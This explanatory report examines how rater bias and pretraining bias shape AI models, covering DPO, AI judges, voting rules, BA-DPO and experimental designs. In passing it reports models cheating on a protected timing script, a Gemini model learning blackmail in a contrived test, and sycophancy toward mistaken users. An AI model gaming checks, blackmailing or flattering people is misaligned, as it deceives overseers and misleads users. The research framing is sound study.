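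In the standard theory of DPO, a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. An 80% preference shifts the log-odds by about 14 at β = 0.1 but by only 2.8 at β = 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues write that smaller values keep the model closer, although their own DPO formula matches the standard theory and they describe β in the usual sense when they discuss PPO. They do report a DPO experiment that agrees with their claim. A run that stops early might produce such a result, since β also scales the size of DPO's updates, but a developer who lowers β to protect a model's opinions will probably change them more.

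The constructed preference pairs matter more than the choice of algorithm in judging whether raters are the main source of bias. Preference data can overturn what a model learned in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but raters rarely choose between opinions in the usual datasets.

### Does SFT do most of the work in a commercial model?

These were small models trained by academics. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes a similar comparison on much larger ones. The company's researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, applied SFT with Gemini's own data mixture, and compared the results with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

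The tests covered how often a model refused harmless requests that looked harmful, how often it answered harmful ones, and what it did in moral dilemmas. In another test, the model had to speed up a program, as measured by a timing script it wasn't allowed to edit, and a grader recorded how often it cheated. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 prompts from real users. The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" results, which surprised the researchers. They warn against applying the finding to other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

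The researchers also say that many of the problems their graders flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. If both models set off the same false alarms, they will look more alike than they are. One reader pointed out that the comparison doesn't separate SFT from pretraining. Another suggested that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning may be weak, in which case the result shows only that this training did little for Gemini. OLMo 3.1, by contrast, acquired its preference for harmless options only after SFT.

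None of the tests measured political opinions or flattery. Still, if later training barely changed Gemini's behavior on these tests, any human rankings used in that training can't have changed it much.

A third reader asked whether "SFT" included training on answers from a model that had been given special instructions. This matters because if SFT shapes most of an assistant's behavior, whoever writes the demonstrations has more influence than whoever ranks the answers, and models now often write the demonstrations.

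### From human rankings to AI feedback

Like OpenAI, Anthropic began by having "human contractors" choose which of two responses was, for example, more helpful or more harmless, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs*.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback, and the company has trained its Claude models with versions of it since 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a method that uses a written list of principles in two stages. First, the model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and learns from the revisions. Then a model chooses which of two answers fits the principles better, and these choices replace human rankings in reinforcement learning. People still write the principles, but they don't have to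 label harmful answers.

AI feedback soon spread beyond harmlessness. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which an ordinary language model supplied all the preferences. The resulting assistants did about as well as those trained on human preferences at summarizing and at helpful and harmless conversation. UltraFeedback made such labels freely available. For each prompt, a language model rated several answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The version that Bhatia and colleagues used has 60,908 pairs, so a developer can run a full round of preference optimization without hiring raters.

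For mathematics and code, a developer may not need a judge, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one or run its code against tests. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) dates the change to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning central to training. He says developers now rely heavily on language models to grade answers that no program can check.

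Lambert also shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. Pretraining's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for all later training rises from 5% to 55%. Much of the new computing goes into long tasks, such as software problems that took a Microsoft model a median of 93 minutes each, and into monitoring and grading the attempts, so these totals don't show that human feedback has become far more important.

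Automatic checks contain no political opinions, but training with them can still change an assistant's behaviour in other ways, and it seems to have changed how sycophantic OLMo 3 is.

### What do the developers say they do now?

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer document, also called a constitution, that explains why it wants Claude to have certain values. According to the company, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for later models, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and "rankings of possible responses". Claude therefore does both jobs that OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, writing example answers and ranking responses. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the constitution's values as the target for the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September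 2026.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published in October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach these values, and that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. In March, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) announced a set of OpenAI tests for how closely its models follow the Spec.

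OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed rules on style and wants style to adapt to people's preferences, but its Model Spec also tells the model not to abandon objectivity based on a guess about what a user wants to hear. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". A grader that follows this passage should mark down a flattering answer that a human rater may choose because they enjoy it.

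These documents describe intentions and methods, but you can't tell from them how many human rankings went into a current model. Anthropic describes data that Claude produces but doesn't rule out also using human labels, and OpenAI says it still learns from real-world use and feedback. Clearly, though, a company can now write down a preference once and have a model apply it to any number of answers.

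This gives employees more direct influence than they had through raters. OpenAI's instruction to reward "epistemic humility" reached InstructGPT through about 40 people, who may have understood it differently or sometimes ignored it. An AI grader would apply a single interpretation to every comparison, so if that interpretation is wrong, the errors don't average out. Fridman's question about the bias of a company's employees is therefore more relevant to assistants trained this way than it was to GPT-4.

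### Can raters influence a model they never rated?

Raters can affect an assistant indirectly if an earlier model learned from their choices and then wrote the new model's training data, as happened with WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals or something similar, while 38% gave a balanced answer. If the sample is typical, refusals make up about 45% of all the WildChat examples on these subjects. The researchers attribute them to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to avoid taking sides. When a Llama model learned from WildChat to be neutral about immigration, it was partly learning OpenAI's policy on refusals and how OpenAI's raters had interpreted it.

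Lambert says in his textbook that developers of open models usually take training data from closed commercial models. Alpaca, for example, was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model whose survey answers Santurkar and colleagues found to be closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

The moon landing example shows how well a skew can carry over from one company's assistant to another's. Raters at the first company preferred the space-race answer 60% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the finished assistant gave it 95% of the time. If a second company uses that assistant's answers as demonstrations, its own model will start at about 95%. A panel of raters with no overall preference would leave it there. To bring the model back to an even split at the same β, the second company's raters would have to prefer the plain account in about 57% of comparisons.

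For the first company, the skew is rater bias, because different raters would have prevented it. The second company could replace all its raters without changing the skew, so for that company it behaves like model bias. The same thing can happen even earlier in training, as it may have with Qwen 2.5. Anthropic has experimented with training a base model on documents that language models wrote, including stories and descriptions of Claude.

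Human rankings can also enter training through the models that grade answers. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training two Qwen models as judges on pairs of answers, each with a human label and a sentence or two from a person explaining the choice. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote a detailed scoring guide for each pair, on average 7.7 times as long as the human explanation, and each guide had to agree with the label. If a rater had picked an answer because it was flattering, Claude would have had to find criteria that favored it, which would make the rater's taste look like a considered standard. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats agreement with human labels as an imperfect target because the labels carry the biases of the people who wrote them.

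Nobody seems to have measured how much of a current assistant's bias comes from human raters indirectly, through training data generated by an earlier model. To measure it, a developer would have to retrain the earlier model with different raters, have it generate new data, and then train the later model on that data.

### What new skews do AI judges add?

AI judges have biases too. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) lists three that researchers found as early as 2023: judges tend to favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. The last is the easiest to deal with, because if a developer shuffles the order, the bias adds noise to the labels but doesn't favour any kind of content.

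A judge's preference for its own kind of writing is harder to remove. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared how a language model and human raters scored feedback written by teaching assistants and by the model. The model rated its own feedback higher than the human raters did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. The result shows that the model and the people had different standards, but not whose were better. At β = 0.1, a judge that picked its own style in 55% of otherwise equal pairs would raise the assistant's use of that style from 50% to 88%.

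An AI judge can agree with people often and still erase a minority's preference. Developers often defend AI judges by citing their agreement with people, and *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision* cites a finding that GPT-4 agrees with human preferences about as often as humans agree with one another. But suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of the space-race answer. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, while a judge that always picks the space-race answer will agree with a random person 60% of the time, so it looks more reliable than a human rater. If a company uses that judge for all its comparisons, the labels will show a 100% preference, as if a single person had rated everything, and the views of the 40% who liked the plain account will be lost before optimization begins.

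Model judges also do worse on unfamiliar material. The same paper cites work by Schwinn and colleagues, who found that models judging harmfulness can perform close to chance on red-teaming attacks, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Replacing human labels is most appealing in these cases because it spares people from reading the harmful answers.

An AI judge has one advantage over a person in that researchers can look inside it. *Opening LLM Judges* identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to a judge's position and length biases, and shows that researchers can switch them off. It warns that someone could use the same method to strengthen the biases.

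*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* treats each AI label as a distorted version of what people would have chosen, and uses human labels to estimate and correct the distortion. This worked better than simply mixing the two kinds of label. With such a method, human rankings could be a small part of the data, but every AI label would be corrected to match them, so a skew in a small panel of raters would spread to all the AI labels.

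## Is rater bias easier to correct than bias from pretraining?

The main argument that rater bias is easier to correct is that doing so takes fewer resources. Preference training uses far less computing than pretraining, and a developer can read the ratings, question the raters, rewrite their instructions and collect a new batch. Developers can't question or instruct the people who wrote the web text used in pretraining.

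This argument has weakened a little. SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining now takes only a small share of the computing at OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers keep training new base models anyway. More importantly, ratings that are cheap to replace can still be hard to correct, because developers have to know what better ratings would look like.

### Can a developer choose better raters?

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues suggest using its methods to choose raters. A company could recruit raters the way governments recruit citizens' assemblies, by sampling ordinary people until the group resembles the population. Or the people an assistant affects could elect representatives to do the rating.

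Recruiting raters better can change an assistant, since models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently. But it only helps with bias caused by differences between the people hired and the people left out. It won't remove a preference that nearly everyone shares, or one that comes from the instructions raters are given.

Conitzer and colleagues propose, but don't test, two other designs that change how the developer uses the ratings. In the first, a jury of several people ranks the same answers and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings, whereas OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison. In the second, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with certain characteristics would rate an answer, then uses it to simulate a panel that matches the population. The developer could then change the panel's makeup without hiring anyone, but the predictions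 may be poor because people in the same demographic group often disagree.

Raters who know how a company will combine their scores may also exaggerate. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, the rater pulls the average down from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. Using the median would remove the incentive, because the median is 6 either way.

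### Is there a neutral way to combine raters who disagree?

Ordinary RLHF already uses a voting rule, although its developers didn't deliberately choose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

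Borda count is a reasonable rule, but other reasonable rules can pick a different winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three accounts of the moon landing: a plain one, one about the space race, and one about the science.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Plain | Space race | Science |
| 4 | Plain | Science | Space race |
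| 9 | Space race | Science | Plain |
| 4 | Science | Plain | Space race |
| 2 | Science | Space race | Plain |

Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so the science account wins with 25 points, against 24 for the space race and 20 for the plain account. Instant runoff eliminates the science account because it has the fewest first places, and the plain account then beats the space race by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities. These form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, the plain account's 12 to 11 win, and the space race comes first.

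Each account wins under one of the rules, even though the raters' preferences stay the same. Some developers use yet another rule, reducing several raters' labels to a majority vote before training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Here each of the three accounts wins one contest, so they tie.

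The mix of answers a developer happens to sample can also affect which one scores highest. If the raters saw a reworded copy of the science account alongside the existing answers and didn't care which wording they got, the space race would win the Borda count by 37 points to 36.5. Language models often produce such near-copies.

A better rule for combining people's rankings won't settle the matter. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's ranking always decides. One condition, for example, is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. Any rule that doesn't let one person always decide must violate at least one condition, so somebody has to choose which to give up.

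With only two answers, these rules all follow the majority, which can lead to the worse choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are in that group and each loses 1 unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 10. Users gain 1.2 units on average from the information, but 80% of them would rate against it. At β = 0.1, the assistant would almost never mention the grant, even if the raters perfectly represented its users.

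Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares. More detailed feedback could help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two linked comparisons from each rater can be enough, under certain conditions, to work out what kinds of people make up the population and in what proportions. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh a large benefit to a few people against a small harm to many.

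Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects the choice. They tested the method on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both sets of judgments scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving. The best version of the new method cut this to 13.4% by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy at predicting which answer raters found more helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

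Most of the improvement came from the cautious scoring, because without it the same model preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of jailbreaks. The conflict in this test was also between two sets of instructions. If it were between two groups of people, scoring near the bottom of the range would give extra weight to whichever group disliked an answer more, which is another political choice.

### Can training subtract the raters' bias?

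Developers can also keep the raters they have and try to remove a known bias during training. Ferrara and colleagues designed BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, to do this. It works as follows:

1. The developer declares an attribute that shouldn't affect the ratings and that a program can detect, such as a woman's name in the signature. Let d be 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't.
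2. Each rater k gets a number θ_k for how much they favour the attribute. The log-odds that this rater prefers B to A become r(B) − r(A) + θ_k × [d(B) − d(A)].
3. Training adjusts the assistant and the θ values together to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If an answer wins with the help of the raters' bias, the comparison changes the assistant less than it would under ordinary DPO. If an answer wins despite the bias, the comparison changes the assistant more.
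4. The developer keeps the assistant and discards the θ values.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the one signed with a woman's name 73% of the time, which is log-odds of about 1. Ordinary DPO treats this preference as a reward gap of 1. At β = 0.1, an assistant trained to the optimum would go from using women's names half the time to using them over 99.99% of the time. BA-DPO can instead set θ to 1 and the reward gap to zero, so the assistant would still use women's names half the time.

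In Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift caused by ordinary DPO. Using one θ for all raters worked about as well as using a separate θ for each, so a developer may not need to know who gave which rating. Methods designed for disagreement between raters did much worse. One of them, Group-DRO, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because it relies on differences between groups and most of this bias was common to all groups.

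The researchers also used real ratings from 227 people, who judged 10,461 comparisons. Ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, and BA-DPO shortened them to 335–341. With these ratings, the right amount of added length to remove is unknown, since some of the longer answers were presumably better. The same raters favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but ordinary DPO hardly increased its use, so BA-DPO had little to correct.

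The method's main limit is that votes don't show how biased the raters are on average, and more ratings can't fix this. If everyone favours women's names, someone has to decide whether that is a bias, which Ferrara and colleagues call "a normative decision". By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model. If that model signed 80% of its answers with men's names, the corrected assistant would too. So the default removes rater bias but leaves any bias from the starting model in place. A developer can instead set a target, such as 50%, but then has to justify it.

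BA-DPO also corrects only the biases the developer declares. When the researchers declared one of two planted biases, the method removed only part of it and left the other in the assistant. Other corrections have a similar problem. A correction for length, used at its published strength, shortened answers to 138 tokens but raised the use of Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

### What does human feedback leave behind?

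If feedback is the easier place to correct bias, it should also be able to correct biases that began in pretraining. The best-known evidence against this concerns dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models the same kinds of message in African American English and in standard American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and another beginning "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, they measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer.

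The models associated the African American English messages with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". In hypothetical trials where a message was the only evidence, they convicted the defendant 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English.

To see how human feedback affected bias, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated the group, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues correctly describe human feedback as widening the gap between open and covert prejudice, but the gap widened because open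 prejudice fell, while covert prejudice didn't clearly change.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback, so Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues trained their own models in *Aligning to What?* (2025). They applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B, mostly using the HH dataset, and one to Mistral. They also tried other preference datasets and three passes through the data instead of one. The covert associations barely changed in any of these tests, while the open ones changed more. DPO usually changed the associations even less when it followed SFT.

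Llama 3 associated both very good and very bad traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English, which differs from the pattern of prejudice Hofmann and colleagues found. Meta's own assistant version, which had much more training, treated the dialects more alike in one test. But it associated nearly every trait more strongly with standard English, so the training may have replaced one skew with another.

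These studies don't rule out that feedback could remove covert prejudice, because none of them used feedback that addressed it. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples teaching a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Barnhart and colleagues translated about 75,000 HH examples into African American English, but those comparisons taught helpfulness and harmlessness in general. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters. A fair test would use pairs in which the better answer ignores the writer's dialect and the worse one doesn't.

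More recent work also finds that training helps most where a prompt names a group openly. Weeber and colleagues had people and models act as landlords and rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a home. People rated transgender women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't transgender, while one tuned Mistral model rated them 0.15 points higher. But the same model showed stereotypes on BBQ, a test that asks questions the text doesn't give enough information to answer and counts how often a model guesses the stereotypical option. It scored 11.9, where 0 means no preference.

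Weeber and colleagues write that tuning reduced bias on BBQ, but their figures show a reduction only for Qwen. The tuned versions of Mistral and the smaller Llama scored much higher than their base models. As with political quizzes, a base model that answers inconsistently may look unbiased. All six tuned models scored highest on age bias, between 17 and 38, and none scored above 6 on race. Developers may have paid more attention to race, although the base models' race scores were also low.

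### Are biases from pretraining harder to remove?

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tried to measure how stable a model's preferences are. They wrote 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and gave each one to a model 30 times. They counted the model as biased on a request if it gave the same answer at least 20 times. They then asked the question in 30 everyday settings, for example which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. A bias is deep if the model usually gives the same answer in these settings, and shallow otherwise.

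This measures repetition rather than prejudice. A model that always picks the monarch butterfly harms nobody. But the released versions of OLMo 3 7B let the researchers see when such preferences appear.

| OLMo 3 7B after | Deep | Shallow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (final) | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

Later training nearly tripled the total, almost entirely by adding shallow biases. After DPO, the stage between the last two rows, the total was 46.2%. Comparing these versions doesn't show whether people or other models judged the pairs, so the increase during DPO isn't evidence of human rater bias. The deepest biases were also the most likely to match the base model's top answer, which SFT had kept in 62% of the deepest cases and 21% of the shallowest.

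Vo and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from the SFT version by retraining it on 60 of these requests, each paired with many different valid answers. This removed nearly the same share of deep biases (42%) as shallow ones (41%). The researchers conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, but they base this on the drop in percentage points, which was 4.5 for deep biases and 10.3 for shallow ones, and there were fewer deep biases to begin with. Rewriting the model's standing instructions removed 15% of the deep biases and 23% of the shallow ones, so the conclusion holds better for prompts than for retraining.

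Before retraining, the model always answered *The Lion King* when asked for a random Disney film, and usually did so in other settings too. After retraining on 60 other requests, it named several films. Similarly, about 100,000 comparisons were enough to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma over freedom and love. A preference from pretraining can therefore be easier to correct than one that all the raters share, if the developer has noticed only the pretraining preference.

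### Can developers filter the data instead?

A developer could also filter the source of a bias out of the pretraining text. So far, filtering has worked mainly against dangerous knowledge and other safety problems. A classifier can recognise pages with instructions for making a weapon, but a stereotype can be spread thinly over millions of ordinary pages.

Filtering can fail to remove dialect prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers already filter out much openly racist text but have no comparable step for covert prejudice. Some language tools also mistake African American English for hate speech. A filter with that fault would delete text written by the dialect's speakers and could leave in politely worded contempt for them.

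Political text looks easier to balance. By Ceron and colleagues' count, deleting under 2% of OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus would leave equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. But no one knows whether the resulting model would be neutral. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left without any political examples, and equal numbers of documents may not be equally persuasive. The cost of pretraining is mainly an obstacle to testing this, because researchers would have to pretrain at least two models.

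SFT datasets are much smaller and easier to filter, but filtering them often fails. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers studied habits that Gemini 3 Flash acquired during SFT, including doubting that the year was 2026 and using blackmail in a contrived test. They trained the base model on 10,000 of OLMo 3's prompts. The model picked up both habits when another Gemini model had written the answers, but largely didn't when trained on OLMo 3's original answers, which came from two other companies' models.

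The researchers then looked for the examples responsible for the doubts about the date and found 734 prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo 3's removed the habit, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The researchers don't know exactly why deletion had so little effect. The remaining Gemini answers may contain milder versions of the habit, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is supposed to be.

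These habits are very different from social or political bias, and a third habit, expressing distress when the model is repeatedly told it is wrong, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. If biases behave like the first two habits, though, a developer who deletes every slanted demonstration may find that the slant comes back. Replacing those demonstrations with better ones should work more reliably, but this requires a writer or a model without the same slant.

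## How can an investigator tell rater bias from model bias?

To tell rater bias from model bias, an investigator has to ask how the model would have behaved with different raters or with perfectly balanced feedback. The best test is to retrain the model under those conditions, but retraining is expensive, and the investigator can rule out some explanations first.

Suppose an assistant too often agrees with users' mistaken claims, such as that muscle turns into fat. Before testing, the investigator should choose the questions, the scoring and the target, then keep them the same, since a change in any of them can look like a change in the model.

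### Compare the model before and after each stage

The easiest test is to ask the same questions of the base model and the copies saved after SFT, preference optimization and any later training. If agreement jumps from 20% to 60% during SFT and then stays there, the preference ratings used afterwards didn't cause the jump.

This identifies the stage where bias rises, but not the cause. A rise during preference optimization could come from the raters' choices, from a reward model that learned those choices badly, or from a small β that exaggerated them. To narrow down the cause, a developer could repeat the stage with the winner of each pair chosen at random. Random labels contain no rater preferences, so any remaining rise would have to come from another source, such as a bias that the reward model inherited from the language model it was built on.

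The investigator also has to compare the right versions of a model. *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 public models from seven families, with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" version of each. One family, InternLM2, has two public base models, and its SFT version descends from the one with less pretraining. Comparing the SFT version with the other base model would confuse the effect of extra pretraining with that of SFT. The "aligned" versions also differ in how they were trained. Four used DPO, while the one from DeepSeekMath used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. An average change across all seven families therefore wouldn't measure the effect of human ratings.

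Base models also pose a problem because they may not respond to a question with an answer. If the investigator rewrites the prompt to suit the base model, the two models have answered different prompts. Gupta and colleagues kept the prompts identical and measured the probability each model gave to the letters A, B, C and so on, instead of using a written reply. This removes the difference in prompts, but it works only for multiple-choice questions, and a base model may still not recognise the format. It's safer to try both identical and adapted prompts, and to distrust a difference between the models that appears with only one kind.

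A base model can also have the beginnings of a bias that doesn't show in its answers. Gupta and colleagues took questions on which an assistant had either given in to a user's wrong suggestion or resisted it. They gave the same questions to the base model and checked whether its internal activity could be used to tell the two groups apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score for four model families was 0.70. Assistants might give in more on certain questions, so the researchers repeated the test without the suggestion, and the score fell to 0.54. The base models' internal activity evidently reflected the suggestion, though the models rarely followed it. For other misleading cues, such as irrelevant facts, the scores with and without the cue were nearly the same.

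Recent base models such as Qwen's may also carry the influence of earlier raters, because their pretraining data contain text written by assistants. An older base model such as Pythia, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, avoids this problem, but results from it might not apply to the model under investigation.

### Have different people judge the same answers

An investigator can isolate the raters' effect on the labels by giving the same pairs of answers to a second pool of people, with the same instructions, pay and time limits. The investigator can then isolate the effect of the instructions by giving new ones to the original pool.

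Investigators can sometimes run a version of this test on existing data. If a company revised its guidelines while the same people were rating, a sudden change in their choices would suggest that the guidelines caused it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for such sudden changes, and for gradual drift within a rater's working session, after accounting for changes in topic and model version. Preference datasets often have timestamps, but they identify the rater less reliably and usually lack records of workload, rest breaks and what the rater had seen earlier.

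This test can easily miss a difference between rater pools that could have a large effect on the assistant. With 1,000 independent judgements from each pool, the margin of error on the difference between them is about four percentage points. Yet at β = 0.1, raising the raters' preference for agreement from 50% to 54% would raise the assistant's rate of agreement from 50% to 83%.

The answers being compared can also hide the raters' influence, because they usually come from the model in training. If the model nearly always agrees with the user, most pairs will contain two agreeing answers, and the two pools of raters will have little chance to show that they differ. The investigator can add some answers, written by someone else, that correct the user. This would reveal the pools' preferences but overstate how much those preferences could have affected the original training.

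*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) shows that replacing the second pool with a language model told to rate as, say, an older woman can seem to work when it doesn't. Such instructions brought models' politeness ratings closer to those of the groups they were imitating. But the models had started out too harsh, with an average rating of 0.38 compared with people's 0.58, and the instructions tended to raise all their ratings. The ratings for only 5 of the 11 groups moved in the direction in which that group differed from people in general. On offensiveness, the more the instructions raised a model's ratings, the worse they matched the group's.

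### Compare the reward model with people on one feature

An investigator may also blame raters for a preference that only the reward model has. To check, the investigator can repeat the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people and reward models judged pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as flattery. Comparing the people's judgments with the reward model's isolates the model's error if the new judges resemble the original raters.

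The judges in that study may not behave like working raters. In most of the study, each judge could do at most three comparisons per feature, could declare a tie and had to justify every choice in writing. A contractor who rates answers all day might be less careful and more easily impressed by jargon. The researchers also suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is the only difference between two answers. People might therefore reject padding in the test that they would overlook, or even reward, in ordinary answers.

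Language models are also poor substitutes for people here. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three commercial models judge the pairs of replies, including replies to opinionated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The models preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. An investigator who used such a model in place of human judges could wrongly conclude that people like flattery.

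### Cross base models with rater pools

The tests so far can't compare the sizes of rater bias and model bias. To compare them, the investigator has to train every base model on every pool's ratings. In the invented example below, each number is the percentage of test questions on which the finished assistant agrees with a mistaken user.

| | Rater pool 1 | Rater pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 60 | 70 |
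| Base model B | 40 | 50 |

Model A averages 65 and model B averages 45, so the base-model effect is 20 points. Rater pool 2 averages 60 and rater pool 1 averages 50, so the rater effect is 10 points. Changing the raters has the same effect on both models, and the base model accounts for more of the differences than the raters do.

Now suppose that model B had scored 70 with pool 2.

| | Rater pool 1 | Rater pool 2 |
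|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 60 | 70 |
| Base model B | 40 | 70 |

The base-model effect falls to 10 points and the rater effect rises to 20, so the raters are now the larger source. But changing the raters adds 30 points to model B and only 10 to model A. This 20-point difference is called an interaction, and it means that neither average effect describes both models well.

When the model and the raters interact, you can't divide the bias into shares that add up. Suppose model B with pool 1 is at 40%. Changing only the model adds 20 points, and changing only the raters adds 30. Changing both adds only 30, so the separate effects, which total 50 points, would explain 167% of the difference.

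The answer also depends on which raters and base models the investigator compares, so it holds only for particular raters and models. If pool 2 came from the same workforce as pool 1 and judged in the same way, the rater effect would be zero, even though a different pool could change the model a great deal. Similarly, the base-model effect would look small if the two base models were trained on nearly the same web text.

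Some interactions appear only because the scores are percentages. If a new pool of raters multiplies the odds of agreement by nine, a model at 10% rises to 50%, but a model at 90% rises only to about 99%. In the standard formula for the best possible assistant, the raters' contribution is added to the starting model's log-odds, so the investigator should also compare the scores as log-odds, though the interaction in the second table would remain.

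Chance can also produce differences. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, some cognitive biases were close to zero in one run and much stronger in another. A 10-point rater effect based on one run per combination might therefore be due to chance. Itzhak and colleagues also considered it unrealistic to pretrain a model several times on different text for such a test, so they used existing base models, as most researchers have to. Those models differ in size and design as well as text, so the base-model effect combines the effects of all three.

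Rater pools can differ in how much they change a model, as well as in which direction. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which compares models trained on differently selected panels, notes that different training data can change a model by different amounts even when the number of training steps is the same. The investigator should therefore record how much each copy has changed from its starting point.

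The investigator also has to choose which language model to build the reward models on. Using the same one for all of them keeps the leanings they inherit constant. Building each reward model on its assistant's own base model is closer to normal practice, but the leanings it inherits are then counted as part of the base-model effect.

The study by Ali and colleagues comes close to a crossed design with real people, and changing the raters' social group had consistent effects across its seven models. But the main results pool those models, so they give an average rater effect and no base-model effect to compare it with. Each participant rated only five of the 1,761 answers, and an answer had about three raters on average. Liberals and conservatives therefore probably didn't rate exactly the same answers, so some of the difference between the models trained on their ratings could come from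 the answers. A cleaner study would have every group rate every answer.

### What if all the raters share the bias?

A crossed design measures differences between pools, so it can't detect a preference that every pool shares, however many raters take part. The investigator needs a standard from outside the ratings:

- **Facts** work for the question about muscle and fat. If every pool prefers the wrong answer, every pool is biased. Telling the raters the correct answer and asking them to choose again would show whether they had been fooled or simply like agreement.
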